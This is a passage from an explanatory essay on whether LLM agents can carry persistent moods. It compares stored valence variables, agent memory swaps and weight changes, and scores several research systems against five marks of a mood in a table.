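A mood stored as a variable can outlast the record of the events that caused it. The forager in the last section worked out its mood from its diary, so it would lose the mood if it lost the diary. An agent with Subaharan's three numbers would keep its state even if someone deleted the whole transcript. If someone deleted the numbers instead, the model could still respond to the hostile messages in the transcript. Deleting the stored state in Sentipolis would leave the emotional memories, and the next reflection could partly rebuild the state from them.

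An engineer could just as easily copy a valence of −0.6 into a new agent, which would then produce gloomy replies although nothing bad had happened to it. Like the forager's drug-raised mood, this state could be a false signal about the new agent's surroundings.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents and left their personas unchanged. Each agent then behaved like the agent whose memories it had received. One of the two had fallen silent before the swap, and the agent that received its memories also took no actions. The researchers compared the wording of each swapped agent's reasoning with that of unswapped copies of both agents. In all 45 turns of one swapped agent and all 43 of the other, the wording was closer to that of the other agent's copy than to that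 of its own. The memories and histories affected behavior more than the persona did, at least for this pair. But the researchers transferred everything the agents remembered, so the result does not show what an emotional state would do alone.

### Weights as temperament

A change to the weights lasts longest. It affects every later conversation with every copy of the model, as when retraining made Gemma much less prone to distress. But it does not respond to how recent sessions went or fade within days, so it is closer to temperament than to mood.

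*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a crowd simulation that makes the same distinction. Each character has five fixed personality scores, plus a valence and an arousal that change. Zare similarly uses Aristotle's terms to separate passing emotions (*pathē*) from a settled disposition (*hexis*). A disposition grows out of repeated episodes, as when a person becomes brave by repeatedly facing danger. Agents that only add notes to a database do not develop dispositions this way, because the model that reads the notes stays the same.

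An agent could in principle carry a mood in its weights by adjusting them slightly after each session and letting the adjustment fade over the following days. None of the systems described here does this.

### The five marks again

The table applies the five marks of a mood from the first section to these systems.

| What persists | Affects many decisions | Driven by past outcomes | Outlasts its cause | Changes how later events count | Drifts back to a baseline |
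|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes searched by topic | Only related ones | Yes | Until deleted | When retrieved | No |
| PsychoAgent's current state | Possibly | By events in the story | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Subaharan's variable | Tone only, as far as tested | By the tone of the conversation | Yes | Only through the replies | Yes, in neutral conversation |
| Sentipolis's state | Mostly conversation, as far as tested | By conversations and reflection | Yes, for hours | Yes, during reflection | Yes |
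| Buscaroli and Tamburini's written mood | Tone more than plans | By the conversation | Yes | Possibly | No fixed baseline |
| Changed weights | Yes | Only during training | Yes | Yes | No |

Sentipolis comes closest to producing a mood, although its characters all return to the same neutral point, while people's baselines differ. The evidence is weakest for the first mark of a mood, because the tests did not measure whether a bad conversation changed a character's choices in unrelated matters.

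Most of these systems only partly meet the second mark, because they respond to the tone of messages rather than to how well things went for the agent. A polite message saying that a task has failed could raise the valence in Subaharan's system. The stress signal in Tiwari's pole-balancing agent responds to outcomes, but that agent has no conversations to carry a mood between.

Two other designs each lack one of the marks of a mood. *A Hormone-inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer language models (HELT)* (2026) adds a layer to a language model that predicts the levels of six chemicals, including dopamine and cortisol, from the text. The paper leaves persistent, gradually fading levels for future work, so for now the layer produces only reactions. *Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars* (2025) simulates hormones that change gradually and uses prompts written to match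 their levels. But the levels follow daily and menstrual cycles, so an agent with these prompts would be in the same state after a day of successes as after a day of failures.
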